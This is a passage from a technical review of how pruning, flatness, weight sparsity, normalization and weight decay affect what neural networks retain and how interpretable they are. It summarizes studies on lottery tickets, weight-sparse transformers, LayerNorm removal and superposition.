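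Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness partly reflects the function a network has to learn. In a synthetic task, they moved the two classes closer together, which required a more precise boundary. Sharpness could increase even when the network still classified every new example correctly.

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) calls the relationship between flatness and out-of-distribution generalization "not totally clear yet". It cites a criticism of the theory behind one successful flatness-seeking method and a study in which flatter models did worse. According to *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024), earlier work had shown that the flatness of the final solution does not fully explain SAM's benefits.

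Jiang and colleagues came closer to a direct test by adding a flatness objective to QAT. On DomainNet with 8-bit weights and activations, accuracy on unseen domains rose from 39.10% to 41.10%, slightly above the full-precision baseline. On PACS at 3 bits, the same objective lowered accuracy from 54.4% to 50.6%. They traced the drop to conflicting gradients for the grid spacing, and a modified method that paused some updates to the spacing reached 55.8%. Each figure is an average of only two runs, so the PACS differences are uncertain. The objective also changes training in other ways, so flatness may not have caused even the DomainNet gain.

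## Pruning and its effect on what a network retains

Pruning sets a weight to zero, however large it is, whereas rounding moves a weight within the grid's range by at most half a grid step. A network can withstand pruning if the deleted weights had little influence on its outputs, or if further training makes up for their loss.

### Choosing which weights to delete

Magnitude pruning, the simplest method, deletes the weights closest to zero. But a small weight can matter a great deal if it multiplies a strong signal. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), instead ranked weights by saliency, the rise in loss that deleting a weight would cause. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the rise from deleting wᵢ alone is, to second order,

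½Hᵢᵢwᵢ²,

where Hᵢᵢ is the curvature of the loss along that weight.

Suppose a neuron computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two unrelated inputs that average zero, and the loss is half the squared error. The loss's curvature along each weight is then the average square of that weight's input. If training reaches zero loss at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.5, the two criteria can disagree.

| Weight | Value | Average squared input | Saliency |
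|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| w₂ | 0.5 | 10 | 1.25 |

Magnitude pruning deletes w₂ and raises the loss by 1.25. Saliency pruning deletes w₁, which is four times as large as w₂, but raises the loss by only 0.2.

Saliency also stays the same when scale-invariant weights shrink, because the curvature rises by the same factor by which wᵢ² falls. But a single magnitude threshold for the whole network can remove more weights from one layer just because weight decay has made that layer's weights smaller.

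The formula is reliable only for limited pruning. Le Cun and colleagues tested it on a digit-recognition network with 2,578 adjustable weights. The sum of the saliencies predicted the loss well for up to about 800 deletions. Beyond that, higher-order terms and interactions between the deleted weights became important.

Modern language models show the same pattern. Wanda, a common pruning method, scores each weight by its size times the strength of its input, which gives the same ranking as saliency in the example above. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to offset the error from pruning. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) compares these methods on OPT-125M, a small language model with a perplexity of 27.6 before pruning. Removing half the weights raised perplexity to 200 with magnitude pruning, 39 with Wanda and 37 with SparseGPT. Removing 90% ruined the model with all three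 methods, and SparseGPT (6,987) did slightly worse than magnitude pruning (6,513).

### Why a degenerate solution need not be sparse

A network can have a flat direction even when deleting any single weight would raise its loss. Suppose a neuron receives the same signal x through two weights, so that it computes (w₁ + w₂)x, and the correct output is 2x. If x² averages 1, the loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)². Every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 is a minimum, with λ = 1/2. But at w₁ = w₂ = 1, each weight has a saliency of 1, and deleting either raises the loss from 0 to 1. The flat direction runs diagonally, so the loss stays at 0 only if both weights change together.

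Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives one coordinate that measures w₁ + w₂ and another that measures w₁ − w₂. The loss does not depend on the second coordinate, so removing it leaves the loss unchanged. If w₂ is fixed at zero instead, retraining increases w₁ to 2 and returns the loss to zero. Weight decay, by contrast, favors w₁ = w₂ = 1, where removing either weight without retraining raises the loss.

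The same thing happens in products of matrices. Suppose a network stores a rank-1 matrix as a product ABᵀ of two 10 × 10 factors. One balanced solution has a single nonzero column in each factor, so at least 180 of the 200 weights are zero. Multiplying both factors on the right by the same rotation matrix changes neither the product nor the weight-decay penalty, but it can make all 200 weights nonzero. If the target has rank 1, the formula given earlier for two-layer linear networks gives λ = 40 for both the sparse and the dense versions.

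Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, dealt with diagonal directions by using the whole Hessian. Their method deletes one weight and adjusts all the others to compensate. The estimated rise in loss is then

w_q²/(2[H⁻¹]_qq),

where [H⁻¹]_qq is the diagonal entry of the inverse Hessian for the deleted weight. In the example with the repeated signal, H has no inverse, so the method adds a tiny constant α to its diagonal. The estimated cost of deleting w₂ falls from 1 to about α, and the adjustment moves w₁ almost exactly to 2.

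Hassibi and Stork found strongly non-diagonal Hessians in every problem they examined. In a nine-weight network that had learned the exclusive-or function, they compared three criteria for choosing which weight to delete: magnitude, saliency based on the Hessian's diagonal, and saliency based on the full Hessian. Each criterion chose a different weight. The network kept zero error without retraining when the full Hessian was used, but could not recover zero error even with retraining when either of the other criteria was used.

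### Separating deletion from retraining

Pruning usually involves deleting particular weights, training the network further, and restricting it to functions that the remaining weights can compute. *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* (Jin, Carbin and colleagues, 2022) investigated which of these three changes explains why pruned image classifiers often generalize better than the originals.

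Jin and colleagues used iterative magnitude pruning, which trains a network, removes the smallest 20% of the remaining weights, resets the learning rate to an early, higher value and trains again. Reaching 1% of the original weights takes about 21 rounds, so the final network has trained far longer than the original. They therefore ran two controls, one that repeated this schedule without removing any weights and one that trained narrower networks for the usual time. They ran both controls with correct labels and with some labels replaced at random.

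| Control | Ordinary labels | Some labels random |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training, no weights removed | as good as pruning or better | worse than pruning on 9 of 13 benchmarks |
| Narrower network, usual training time | worse than pruning on 4 of 5 benchmarks | at most 2.1 points worse than pruning |

With ordinary labels, the gain comes from the extra training, not from sparsity. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, extra training without pruning matched pruning at every sparsity that left more than 1% of the weights.

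Having fewer weights helps when some training labels are random. Pruning improved VGG-16's test accuracy by 5.2 percentage points when 15% of the labels were random and by 34.6 points when 60% were. The unpruned network fitted wrong labels almost as well as correct ones, and its training loss on the two differed by at most 0.13. After pruning, the difference was between 1.38 and 2.97. Narrower networks benefited similarly, so most of this effect does not depend on which weights the pruning method deletes.

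### Lottery tickets

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) tested whether a sparse network could have learned the task from the start. They pruned trained networks, reset the surviving weights to their initial values and trained again. If the sparse network then matched the original, they called it a winning ticket. On handwritten digits, a winning ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 2.5 times as fast as the same sparse network with new random weights, and was half a percentage point more accurate.

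This suggested that the mask, the list of surviving weights, works only with those weights' initial values. Zhou, Lan and colleagues found in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) that keeping the signs of the initial values was enough for the mask to work. They also found masks that gave an untrained random network 86% accuracy on handwritten digits, so choosing a mask can be a form of training.

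In larger networks, resetting the weights to their initial values usually fails, so researchers instead rewind them to a point early in training. In *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied what the mask contributes in this case by defining a subspace in which all the deleted weights are zero. They found that, at higher sparsities, pruning succeeded when this subspace still crossed the low-error region around the previous solution. Retraining then returned to that region, and error did not rise along the straight line between successive solutions. When error did rise along that line, the sparse network was also less accurate.

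A mask therefore favors solutions near the one that produced it. *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (Adnan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Evci and colleagues, which found that tickets effectively relearn the original pruned solution. This also explains why a mask usually fails on a network with a different random initialization. Reordering the neurons in a layer leaves the function unchanged, so two networks can learn similar solutions with their neurons in different orders. A mask made for one order then deletes the wrong weights in the other.

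Adnan and colleagues tested this by matching the neurons of two trained networks and reordering the mask to fit the second. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the second network did better with the reordered mask than with the original, and on CIFAR-10 the advantage grew with sparsity. The resulting networks' predictions also differed more from each other than those of retrained tickets did. But to find the order, they had to train the second network fully without pruning, and the method still worked poorly when it started from the initial weights instead of weights that had been trained briefly. The reordered mask therefore includes information about a solution the second network had already found.

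### Masks from networks that have grokked

Modular addition offers a clearer test, because a pruning mask could favor either memorizing or the general rule. In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) saved masks at different stages of training, applied them to the network's initial weights and trained again. Masks from after the network had generalized almost eliminated the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing. With masks from before that point, the new network did not fully generalize, and its test accuracy followed that of the network the mask came from.

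Sparsity alone did not produce this effect. Networks with just as many remaining weights, but with masks chosen at random or by three standard methods before training, generalized more slowly than the unpruned network. Dense networks rescaled to the sparse network's starting norm were also slower. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that structure matters and that a smaller norm does not explain the effect. The norm control is weaker evidence because the efficiency argument for grokking concerns the norm of the final solution, and all these networks ended up with similar squared-weight norms.

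With a suitable mask that removed 81% of the weights, the network also generalized fully without weight decay. In another experiment, the researchers froze the weights of a network that had memorized its training data and trained only a mask that selected which weights to keep. Average test accuracy rose to 92% after 2,000 epochs, whereas ordinary training with weight decay had reached 100% by epoch 1,400. The memorizing network therefore already contained a subnetwork that mostly followed the rule, although finding it required further optimization.

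These tests reused the same initial weights, so they do not show that a mask for modular addition would work in a new network. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) similarly concludes, from models small enough to inspect, that a ticket consists of both a mask and its initial values.

### What average accuracy hides

A pruned network can keep nearly the same average accuracy while making errors on different examples. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet at each level of pruning. They counted the classes whose accuracy changed significantly relative to the average, and the test images for which the networks' most common prediction changed.

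| Compression | Accuracy | Classes affected, of 1,000 | Images with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Rounded to 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| Rounded to 8 bits, fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

The results at 30% are close to what chance would produce. With a 5% significance threshold, about 50 of 1,000 classes would seem affected if nothing had changed. Even 16-bit rounding, which is almost harmless, changed the answer on about 2,000 images. The effects at 70% and 90% are far too large to be due to chance.

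Hooker and colleagues conclude that rounding causes less uneven damage than pruning. But their main comparison is between 8-bit rounding and 90% pruning, which lowered accuracy by four points. When 8-bit rounding and 30% pruning gave the same average accuracy, 76.46%, rounding affected more classes.

The images with changed answers were hard even for unpruned networks, which classified about 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all test images. In a study, 85 participants judged that 20% of these images had a wrong or inadequate label and that 44% required a fine distinction between similar classes. For other images, both figures were 9%. Hooker and colleagues say the loss from pruning falls on the long tail of unusual cases.

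Jin and colleagues found that pruning helped when the training data included random labels. A wrong label and a genuine but unusual example both require the network to learn an exception. If pruning removes the capacity for exceptions, it helps when most of them are errors and does harm when they are genuine. They also found that pruning worsened the fit to groups of training examples only at relatively high sparsity, and that narrower networks had the same weakness.

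*As easy as PIE* (Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on text with two kinds of language model and eight pruning methods. In the datasets where a text can have several labels, pruning changed predictions in common and rare classes alike, so the rarity of a class is not always the cause. The affected texts tended to be longer and harder to read, and many had a strong influence on training.

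Whether pruning harms one group more than another can also depend on whether the harm is measured in absolute or relative terms. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) reports word error rates for a speech model on English accents. At the deepest level of pruning, the rate rose from 11.1% to 17.8% for US speakers and from 15.8% to 24.8% for speakers from India and South Asia. The gap between the groups widened from 4.7 to 7.0 percentage points, but the relative increase was about 60% for both.

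### What pruned language models can still do

A pruned model that answers a question wrongly may still hold the information. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B with Wanda. Accuracy on open questions fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. They also tested the pruned model on questions that the original model had answered correctly both in its own words and as multiple choice. For 12% of these questions in English and 39% in Swahili, the pruned model still chose the right option but no longer produced the answer itself.

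In such cases, the first word or word fragment of the right answer typically ranked third or fourth among the model's predictions. When ten answers were sampled per question, at least one was correct for 56.3% of questions, compared with 57.0% before pruning, although accuracy with the single most likely output had dropped by nine points. Ten attempts make success easier, so this shows that the pruned model can still produce the answer, but not that it is as useful as before. Recovery was rare in Bengali and Telugu, where more of the knowledge may be gone.

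Models that reason at length before answering often fail to stop. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (Nguyen, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested a pruned 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems that the original had solved. As sparsity increased from 50% to 60%, the share of runs that never finished rose from 3.8% to 16.8%, while the share that finished with a wrong answer rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%. About 41% of the unfinished runs at 60% sparsity already contained the right answer, and many ended in repetitive loops. Adding a fixed direction to the model's internal signals made more runs finish and raised accuracy without changing any weights. Given the original's reasoning, the model pruned to 70% sparsity was still more likely to stop where the original had stopped than earlier on, but the probability of stopping there was only about 4%, compared with 92% at 60% sparsity.

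Removing whole layers seems to destroy more. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that average accuracy on simple arithmetic fell from 72.5% to 29%, and retraining recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

Pruning can also remove memorized text. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) pruned GPT-2-XL and two Pythia models by removing attention heads that contributed little to predicting Wikipedia text. The pruned models reproduced training passages word for word less often, while their perplexity on the Wikipedia text stayed level or improved. Removing heads at random sometimes suppressed even more passages, but it raised GPT-2-XL's perplexity from 10 to 147, so a drop in memorization is informative only if the model keeps its other abilities.

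### What pruning shows about the original solution

Deleting weights without retraining tests the original solution directly, but only along the axes of individual weights. If half the weights can be deleted without raising the loss, the solution had at least that much redundancy. A solution may still be highly degenerate even when no weight can be deleted, as in the example with the repeated signal. In that example, pruning and retraining removed an unused direction and left λ at 1/2, so the sparse network was no more degenerate than the dense one.

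The curvature of the loss limits how many weights one round of pruning can remove. Paul and colleagues derived an approximate limit from the eigenvalues of the Hessian. It matched their results for random pruning, where flatter solutions tolerated more deletions. Magnitude pruning did slightly better than the limit because it tended to prune along flatter directions. They also found that successful retraining creates new small weights, which the next round can delete. High sparsity after several rounds is therefore evidence that the architecture has good sparse solutions, but not that the first solution was close to any of them.

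Pruning by itself limits the functions a network can compute, and the choice of data influences which behavior remains within that limit. A saliency score depends on the examples used to calculate it, so weights that matter only for other inputs can look dispensable. *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) uses this dependence by adding pairs of contrasting inputs to the Hessian calculation. Across nine language models, this improved scores on social bias tests compared with standard pruning, without affecting perplexity.

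## Choosing settings to make networks easier to interpret

Some researchers have changed sparsity, normalization or weight decay to produce networks that people can understand. They mainly measure success by the size of the smallest circuit that performs a task, whether each neuron responds to a single recognizable concept, and whether they can calculate exactly how much each part of the network contributes to an output.

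A network can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and none of them guarantees that an explanation is correct. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, propose five further tests. An explanation should credit the right parts of the network, cover most of the behavior, and stay the same across random seeds and settings. The parts it names should be necessary and sufficient for the behavior, and people should be able to use the explanation. They warn that researchers often show how understandable an explanation is but focus less on whether it matches what the model does.

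### Training with almost all weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which each neuron has only a few connections, which makes it hard for the network to spread one concept over many neurons. After every AdamW update, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero.

Suppose a matrix has four weights, of which only two can be nonzero, currently 0.80 and 0.05. An update changes the four to 0.79, 0.04, −0.06 and 0.01. The procedure keeps the two largest in magnitude, 0.79 and −0.06, so a new connection replaces an old one. Unlike quantization-aware training, the procedure has no full-precision copy of the weights to accumulate small updates, so a deleted weight starts again from zero at each step. Adam still keeps running averages for every weight, however.

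Training begins with all weights in use, and the number allowed to be nonzero falls steadily over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. Gao and colleagues also set three quarters of the activations to zero at many points in the network. They chose RMSNorm over LayerNorm because LayerNorm subtracts the mean, which would turn zeros into other numbers.

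The models learned to predict Python code. To measure circuit size, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they trained a mask that keeps some nodes and replaces each of the others with its average activation over the training data. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, the running sum of signals that passes through a transformer. They looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer, and counted its edges, the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes.

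Circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Deleting only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task, so those nodes were necessary for it.

However, counting edges favors sparse networks. A dense network in which 40 nodes feed into 40 others has 1,600 edges between them, while a sparse network with the same 80 nodes has far fewer. A 16-fold reduction in edges could therefore come with a much smaller reduction in nodes.

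### How one circuit closes a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works as follows:

1. The first feed-forward layer reads the token that opens the string. One neuron is positive for either kind of quote and so detects that a string has begun. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the quote detector as its key. Its query is nearly constant, so at the end of the string the head attends to the opening quote.
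3. The head copies the quote type from that position. A positive value raises the score of a closing double quote, and a negative value raises the score of a single one.

This circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and the head's two channels to the rest of the network. Some of the nodes have the same meaning across all the training data, but others also respond to something else.

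A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages these detections over all the tokens so far, so its signal weakens as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets among 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, the same as one among 20. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The successful prediction is better evidence for this explanation than a small edge count, because it was tested on inputs that the researchers had not used to find the circuit.

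The bracket circuit is also harder to isolate. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task. They interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

### The cost of sparse weights

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply large, full blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights prevent this. Gao and colleagues think such networks are unlikely ever to match dense ones in efficiency. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Leo Gao writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that having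 to train a new model is a downside the team accepts in return for clean circuits.

At a fixed total size, fewer nonzero weights gave smaller circuits but a higher pretraining loss. Wider models improved this trade-off. Longer training lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so the models were harder to interpret by this measure.

Fewer connections don't make every aspect of a network simpler. In another test, Gao and colleagues replaced each activation in a circuit with one of two values to see whether its exact size mattered. This time, models with more nonzero weights generally did better, although their circuits were larger.

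A sparse model might still help explain a dense one. The researchers trained a sparse model together with maps that translate its signals into those of an existing dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quote type and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect, and the researchers describe both results as preliminary.

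### Small circuits that work differently from the model

Pruning can find a small circuit that solves a task differently from the original network. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on models trained on short stories and counted nodes instead of edges. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The main result therefore mostly holds when circuit size is measured in nodes.

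Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes reached over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes needed for the real task of choosing between "he" and "she". Training would not have rewarded the nonsense rule, so the pruning method must have built the circuit out of parts that served other purposes.

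Another test used sentences with two names, in which the final pronoun refers to the first person named. All the sentences used for pruning named one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The original model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it must mostly have matched the first name. Yet many of the 77 pruning runs that succeeded on the pruning data produced circuits that almost always failed on same-gender sentences, because they chose the opposite gender to the second name.

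These failures don't directly apply to the Python circuits, because Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their average. Setting them to zero usually gave smaller circuits. Drori suspects that using averages would be more faithful, but the pronoun task then required about 100 nodes. Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed and leaves open whether weight-sparse training is worthwhile.

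Normalization contributes to the problem. Suppose ten nodes each add 1 toward the right answer, and the whole signal has a length of 100. After normalization, their combined contribution is 0.1. If pruning keeps only one of these nodes but shrinks the signal to a length of 5, that node alone contributes 0.2. When Drori fixed the normalization scales at their values in the full model, the circuits became much larger. Fixing the scales made circuits from a larger model generalize more like the original, but it had the opposite effect in a smaller model.

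### Pruning an ordinary network does not have the same effect

Pruning a trained network would produce sparse weights with much less compute. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether it also makes circuits smaller in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The study removed 70% or 90% of the weights with the pruning method Wanda, trained the network further to recover accuracy, and looked for the circuit behind each of 100 image classes. It measured circuit size by counting nodes, limited the rescaling by normalization layers, and compared circuits that reproduced their own models' decisions equally well.

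Pruning made the weights more modular, meaning they split more cleanly into groups with few connections between them. By Zhang's measure, modularity rose from 0.27 to 0.54 at 70% sparsity and to 1.03 at 90%. But the average circuit used slightly more nodes after pruning, 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points above the dense model's 15.0%. Circuits in the pruned models had a third to a ninth as many weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network.

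A control network given the extra training without pruning also had slightly larger circuits, though the increase was smaller. The circuits appear to be meaningful, because in a network pruned to 70% without further training, restoring the deleted weights inside a class's circuit undid most of the damage to that class, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere helped much less.

The contrast with weight-sparse training suggests that a network needs to learn under a sparsity constraint, instead of having its connections removed afterward. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the studies also differ in sparsity, task and type of data. Zhang, Yan and colleagues rewrote the weights of trained models as products of sparse matrices and found smaller circuits, so training from scratch may be unnecessary.

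### Reading single weights and single neurons

In a weight-sparse model, even individual weights can have a recognizable role. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is a digit". To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

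On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' Python model passed reliably. The cleanest comparison is between two models from Drori with the same architecture and training data. In the sparse model 9.6% passed, compared with 1.5% in the dense one. In Pythia-70M, another dense model, 0.4% passed.

Single weights in a dense model usually have tiny effects, which are hard to describe reliably, so the test partly measures the size of a weight's effect. But the sparse models also did better when the weights compared had effects of similar size. The rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. Most nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no rule that passed the test, although some may follow patterns that a short rule about nearby tokens cannot express.

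Limiting how many neurons are active at once is a more direct way to get one concept per neuron. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories. Each feed-forward layer had 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active could pass on a signal. They scored neurons by having a language model describe each one from the texts that activated it most, then use the description to predict which of 20 new examples would activate it.

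These predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. A dense model with as many neurons as the sparse model scored 66.7%, so width explains only a small part of the gain. The dense model with the same loss had an eighth as many neurons per layer, which gives a rough idea of how much extra width sparsity requires. Circuits for single predictions typically needed about 12 neurons, but the study does not compare them with circuits in a dense model.

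Ordinary models may also be easier to interpret than researchers have assumed. Many researchers interpret models with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's signals as a sum of a few features from a long list. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a language model's feed-forward layers provide as sparse a description of its computation as such features do. If this holds widely, it weakens the case for expensive retraining.

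### Removing LayerNorm after training

Normalization layers make attribution inexact. Just before a transformer computes its output scores, the final LayerNorm takes the sum of contributions from all the earlier parts and divides it by a number that depends on every contribution. Each part therefore also changes the effect of the others.

In a simplified case, part A contributes (3, 0) and part B contributes (0, 4). Normalization divides their sum by its length, and the score is the first coordinate of the result. The sum (3, 4) has length 5, so the score is 3/5 = 0.6. Without B, the score would be 3/3 = 1, so the effect of B is −0.4. Direct logit attribution, a common shortcut, keeps the original divisor of 5 and therefore gives B an effect of 0.

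Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed all the LayerNorm layers from the four GPT-2 models. They replaced the varying divisor in each layer with a fixed average, which leaves only a linear operation. Replacing every layer at once ruined the model, so they replaced one at a time and fine-tuned the network after each replacement. An added penalty kept the size of the signal similar at different positions in the text. The table gives the loss on new text from the dataset used for fine-tuning.

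| Model | Original | Fine-tuned, with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned, LayerNorm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 |

The middle column is the right comparison, because fine-tuning alone lowers the loss on this dataset. Removal raised the loss by 0.014 to 0.067, which raises perplexity by about 1% to 7%. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. On the Pile, the largest model's median loss was close to the original's, but its average loss was 130 because it failed badly on a few unusual texts.

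For the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, the average error of direct logit attribution fell from 49% of the true effect to 0%. The error must be zero because nothing nonlinear remains between the heads' contributions and the output scores. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how the output would change if one internal signal took its value from another input. Its accuracy did not improve significantly, and Baroni and colleagues conclude that other nonlinear operations in the transformer probably cause most of its error.

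Removing layer normalization also changed how the networks work. GPT-2 Medium became overconfident, and three neurons that had helped regulate its confidence no longer had any effect. Activations at the first token, normally several times larger than those at other tokens, shrank to a similar size. An attribution that is exact for the modified network may therefore be wrong for the original.

These experiments show that a trained GPT-2 can work without LayerNorm after some adjustment. They do not show that training without normalization leads to clearer solutions, because every model learned its main abilities with LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues also did not measure circuit size or how many concepts each neuron represents. Circuits from these networks would be worth studying, since pruning could no longer rely on the rescaling that Drori found.

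### Weight decay and the number of features

A network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Overlap makes a network harder to read because one internal signal can then reflect several features. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) found that weight decay controls the amount of superposition in a toy model.

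The model receives a list of n features, most of them zero in any one example, compresses it into m dimensions and tries to reconstruct it. Each feature has a weight vector that both stores it and reads it out. Strong weight decay left about m features with vectors of substantial length and shrank the rest to almost nothing. Weak decay let nearly all features keep a vector, so their directions had to overlap. To get the strongest superposition, the researchers used negative decay, which pushes each vector toward length 1.

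A calculation for a single feature shows why decay removes rare ones. Let p be the probability that the feature is active and q the squared length of its vector. Active features have values between 0 and 2, with an average square of 4/3. Without overlap, and with an ordinary penalty of strength μ, the loss from this feature is

(4/3)p(1 − q)² + μq.

The minimum is at q = 1 − 3μ/(8p), or at q = 0 if p is below 3μ/8. With μ = 0.001, the network drops any feature that appears in fewer than about 1 in 2,700 examples. This threshold is not exact for AdamW, which Liu and colleagues used.

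A tidy representation leaves out these features. Suppose there are 1,000 features and 50 dimensions, and each feature's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. If the network represents only the 50 most common features, it misses about 40% of all feature occurrences. With strong superposition, it represents all 1,000, but they interfere with each other. The average squared overlap between 1,000 unit vectors in 50 dimensions is at least 0.019. In the toy model, this interference usually increased the loss less than leaving out features did, so networks with more superposition had a lower loss at the same size.

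Weak superposition also does not ensure one concept per neuron. Rotating the hidden space changes neither the outputs nor the penalty, as with the matrix factors discussed under pruning. A network could therefore store 50 features in perpendicular directions and still spread each one over all 50 hidden units. Weight decay can limit how many features the network stores, but it does not align them with neurons.

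The evidence from real language models is indirect. Liu and colleagues examined four model families with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters and treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. The average squared overlap between the tokens' output vectors was roughly 1/m, where m is the model's width, and the part of the loss that depends on width fell almost in proportion to 1/m. Both results match strong superposition in the toy model. However, random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the first result is weak evidence of how training arranged the vectors.

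The study did not vary weight decay in these language models. Liu and colleagues also point out that language models have strong superposition without negative decay, and suggest that the cross-entropy loss may contribute to it. Weight decay may therefore affect superposition much less in language models than in the toy model. Han and colleagues have already trained models at eleven decay values, so measuring the overlaps in those models would test this directly.

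### Regularization can also mix features

A neuron can represent several concepts even when the network has enough neurons to give each concept its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues showed this in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2023), using a small network that reconstructs one feature at a time. In one version, they penalized the sum of the hidden neurons' absolute activations, a common way to encourage sparsity.

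For a feature with weight vector w, the reconstruction loss is (1 − ‖w‖²)², if the other features do not interfere. With a penalty of strength β, each weight wₖ grows or shrinks at a relative rate of

4(1 − ‖w‖²) − β/|wₖ|.

The first term is the same for all the feature's weights, but the second is most harmful to small ones. Only the largest weight therefore tends to remain, which leaves the feature on a single neuron. The random starting values decide which neuron that is, and two features can end up on the same one, so the result is less ideal for interpretation than it looks.

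With n features and m neurons, the expected number of pairs of features that share a neuron is n(n − 1)/(2m). For 256 features and 4,096 neurons, that is about 8 pairs, even though there are 16 neurons for every feature. In about half of these pairs, the two weights have opposite signs. The ReLU at the output then blocks the interference, so nothing in training pushes the features apart. Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can have a similar effect.

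Ordinary weight decay does not cause this competition in the same model. A squared penalty shrinks all the weights by the same fraction, so their proportions stay the same and no single neuron comes to dominate. The result therefore gives more reason for caution about penalties that favor sparse activations than about weight decay. It also shows that widening a network reduces accidental mixing but does not eliminate it.

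### Removing degenerate directions before reading a network

In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues proposed using degeneracy to simplify a network after training. They argue that weights that do not affect the computation can hide its structure. For example, someone studying the earlier neuron that receives one signal through two weights could ignore the difference between the weights.

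The same can happen in a whole layer. If its activations never vary along some direction, the weights that read from that direction contribute only a constant. If later layers don't use a direction, the weights that write to it have no effect on the output. The proposed method removes such directions and chooses new axes for what remains, in the hope that each new feature interacts with only a few features in the next layer.

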